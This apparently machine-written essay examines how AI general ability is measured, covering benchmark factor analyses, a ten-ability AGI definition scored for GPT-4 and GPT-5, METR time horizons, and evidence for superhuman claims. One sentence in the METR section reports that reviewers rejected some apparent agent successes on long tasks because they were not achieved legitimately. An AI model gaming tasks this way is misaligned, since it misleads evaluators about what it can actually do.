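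Model size may account for some of the common factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 sets of language and reasoning puzzles. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation and rose with the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. When Kearns included size in the analysis and allowed for the S-shaped relationship between ability and scores, the dominant factor split into three, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the apparent general ability mostly reflected model size.

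That conclusion seems too strong. A version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size gave almost the same shares, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve probably reduced the dominant factor's share more than size did. A similar adjustment had the opposite effect on Zhu's data, raising the first factor's share to 91.8%. Other researchers have found three factors or eight, depending on their models, tests and rules for counting. Benchmark scores tend to rise together in all these analyses, but the estimated number of abilities involved varies.

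### Why a common factor is not human intelligence

Even a very strong common factor wouldn't show that models have the general ability that psychologists study in people, because a factor describes how test-takers differ from one another. If a college tested fifty beginners on horse anatomy, first aid and feeding, the keener ones would probably do better on all three, and their scores would have a common factor even though none of them was a vet.

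The factor may also have different causes in people and in AI. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that, unlike the people in a psychological study, models are not independent members of a population. Developers build each one to improve on earlier ones, train them on much of the same text, and work to raise their scores on known benchmarks. Any of these could make scores rise together even if no single ability caused them to.

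Psychologists have a similar dispute about people. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical g, a pattern in test scores, from a causal g, which would be a single capacity that produces the pattern. The statistical pattern is well established, but some psychologists think it arises because different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. The statistical g typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores, while Krakauer found that it accounted for 90% among 19 AI models on five benchmarks. The higher figure could simply reflect a sample that included both weak and strong models, so it doesn't mean that AI is more generally intelligent than people.

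Krakauer also reports that the first factor's share fell from 92% to 64% as companies began releasing models specialised for reasoning. The drop could mean that AI abilities are becoming more varied, but the 64% figure comes from four models on four benchmarks, which is far too few to show a trend.

A better reason to take human g seriously is that it predicts things outside the tests, such as job performance and success in education. AI researchers could look for similar evidence by checking whether models that score higher on a general factor also do better at new kinds of work. Their performance on that work would then be the evidence of general ability, with the factor as a convenient summary.

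### Scoring AI on human cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* starts from a theory of human abilities, so it doesn't need to find a common factor among models. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with mental abilities at least as broad and strong as those of a "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and more than thirty other researchers took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on mental tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, so a system that fully matched the adult in all ten would score 100%.

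| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 earned 90% of the available points on the first four abilities but only 35% on the other six. It scored zero on long-term memory storage because it couldn't retain what it learned in one conversation for later ones. Written exams would have shown mostly the abilities it was best at.

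These scores are from 2025, and later models would surely score higher. Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. The weakness in vision, at least, has lasted, since most of the mistakes that the best models made on easy questions in late 2026 involved pictures.

One objection is that a total can hide a serious gap. As Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, a system could score 90% while being unable to form any new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes penalising uneven profiles by replacing the ordinary average with a generalised mean:

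M = [(a₁ᵖ + a₂ᵖ + … + a₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Each a is the share of points earned for one ability, and a smaller p makes the weak abilities matter more. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, which is 57% for GPT-5. When p is 0.5, GPT-5 gets about 49%. As p approaches 0, its score falls to 0%, because a zero on any one ability makes the whole score zero. Combining the results for many values of p gives GPT-5 about 24%.

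So GPT-5 could be more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way, depending on how much strengths can make up for weaknesses in the total score. This scoring choice doesn't affect when a system reaches AGI, since every version gives 100% only to a system with full marks for all ten abilities. The definition is therefore more useful for judging whether AI has reached human level than for measuring the distance left. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

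Kearns's deeper objection is that a theory of human abilities may not fit AI. Researchers distinguished abilities such as working memory and reasoning by studying how people's scores vary, and the abilities of AI systems may divide differently. One reply is that the definition lists things that well-educated adults can do, and anyone can check whether a system does them, so the theory doesn't have to describe how AI works. For example, a system that can't recall last week's conversation lacks an ability people have, whatever its internal structure.

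The definition also involves choices that can't be derived from the theory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, counts the clear comparison group and the long history of the tests as strengths. But it notes that AI researchers chose how to adapt and weight the tests and where to set the pass mark, and says that such choices need to be disclosed. The pass mark of 100% requires mastery of all ten abilities, which goes beyond having a college degree, so some well-educated adults would presumably not meet the "well-educated adult" standard.

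Another disagreement is whether an AI system without long-term memory can make up for it by searching its notes or rereading a long record of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they become inefficient and unreliable when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Someone who cares only about results could reply that a vet with a poor memory and excellent notes may still treat horses well. Both sides could test this by giving a system several weeks of connected work and checking whether it makes better use of its experience over time.

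### Measuring ability in human working time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a scale with a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a person. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success to the human completion time, and the agent's time horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take these professionals two hours, though it will often finish much faster than they do.

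A model's success can vary widely between tasks near its time horizon. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, and puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days. If that rate has continued, the best models in December 2026 would have horizons of more than 50 hours. METR warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But Kinniment and colleagues, who carried out that update,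 say the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

The figures depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Marking is also a problem. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agents hadn't achieved them legitimately.

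Tasks that take humans longer also aren't always harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon could double at a steady rate even in periods when the underlying ability was growing faster or slower.

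Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale. This is some evidence that the two measure related things. But both have risen over time, and two quantities that rise together will correlate closely even if they measure different abilities.

Time horizons are also a poor way to look for superhuman ability. METR usually bases a task's length on how long it took the people who completed it, so a long horizon shows that a system can do what skilled people can do given enough time. A problem that no person can solve has no human completion time, even if an AI system solves it. The people in METR's studies also lacked the background knowledge they would have in their own jobs. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do what an experienced employee does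 in a day.

### Superhuman on a test, in a field and in general

"Superhuman" can describe a test score, ability in a whole field, or intelligence in general, and each claim needs much more evidence than the one before.

The claim "superhuman on this test" is the easiest to establish. Kearns notes that researchers often use "superhuman" for a model that beats average human accuracy on a benchmark. The Google DeepMind levels reserve the word for a system that outperforms everyone, which is closer to what most readers would expect. Evidence that a model is superhuman on a test would be a reliable lead over the best available specialists, working under fair conditions with a correct answer key. Claude Opus 5 beat all 12 accountants in Mercor's study, which shows only that it was better than those 12 on four tasks. A single accountant who got full marks in less time would cast doubt on a stronger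 claim.

A claim that AI is superhuman in a field has to cover the field's main tasks, including ones that are hard to turn into questions. Chess is the simplest case because playing against the best players tests the whole skill. Chess programs have beaten world champions since the 1990s, and those wins support the claim without a separate exam.

Mathematics is harder to judge. The best evidence comes from problems that specialists tried and failed to solve, such as the exponent of matrix multiplication. GPT-6 Astra's 3% on a list of open problems may be better evidence than its 98% on FrontierMath, because mathematicians had solved none of the open problems when the test began. But some of those problems may have had little attention, so solving two of them doesn't prove that Astra is better than the best mathematicians.

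Mathematicians also choose which questions to study and recognise which results matter. If specialists remained much better at these tasks, a system could be superhuman at proving theorems without being superhuman at mathematics as a whole. In a fair comparison, AI systems and leading mathematicians would spend several years on problems they chose themselves, and other mathematicians would then judge the results without knowing who had produced them.

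"Superhuman intelligence" is a far broader claim. *A Definition of AGI* treats superintelligence as a later stage than AGI and defines it as AI that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". A chess program would not meet this definition, and neither would a system that knew as much as an average specialist in each of a hundred fields. That system would have a greater range than any person, but the best specialists would still beat it in every field.

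High scores in a few fields can't establish that an AI system has human-level or superhuman intelligence, partly because researchers tend to test what is easy to test. Suppose there are 100 kinds of mental work, and a system greatly exceeds people at 70 of them but is weak at the other 30. If researchers pick five kinds at random, they have about a 16% chance of seeing no weakness. If they pick 20, the chance is less than 0.1%. But if they pick only kinds of work with answers that a computer can check, and the system is strong at all of those, even 50 tests won't reveal its weaknesses.

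Good evidence for superhuman intelligence would therefore include success on tasks chosen by people who didn't know the system's strengths, and on open-ended work as well as exams. Discoveries in many unrelated fields would help, especially if the system had chosen the questions itself. A failure counts against the claim if the system had a fair chance and people do the task well. One odd mistake wouldn't refute it, since people make those too. But METR's staff found that none of the tests models designed for them were useful, and neither of two leading models met the standard for an employee at Epoch AI. These results are hard to reconcile with a large lead over people in virtually every field.

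Some people argue that superintelligence is close because AI is improving quickly. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes an estimate based on AECI, a combined capability index for Anthropic's models. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) notes that if such acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. The argument is worth taking seriously because AI that speeds up AI research could produce further gains sooner than past trends suggest.

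A scale built from benchmark scores doesn't define superintelligence, so someone has to decide what level would count and why. Apparent accelerations can also be spurious. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, their method for detecting accelerations wrongly found one 38% of the time. METR thinks AI probably drove much of the recent speed-up, but this isn't certain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports that judgement.
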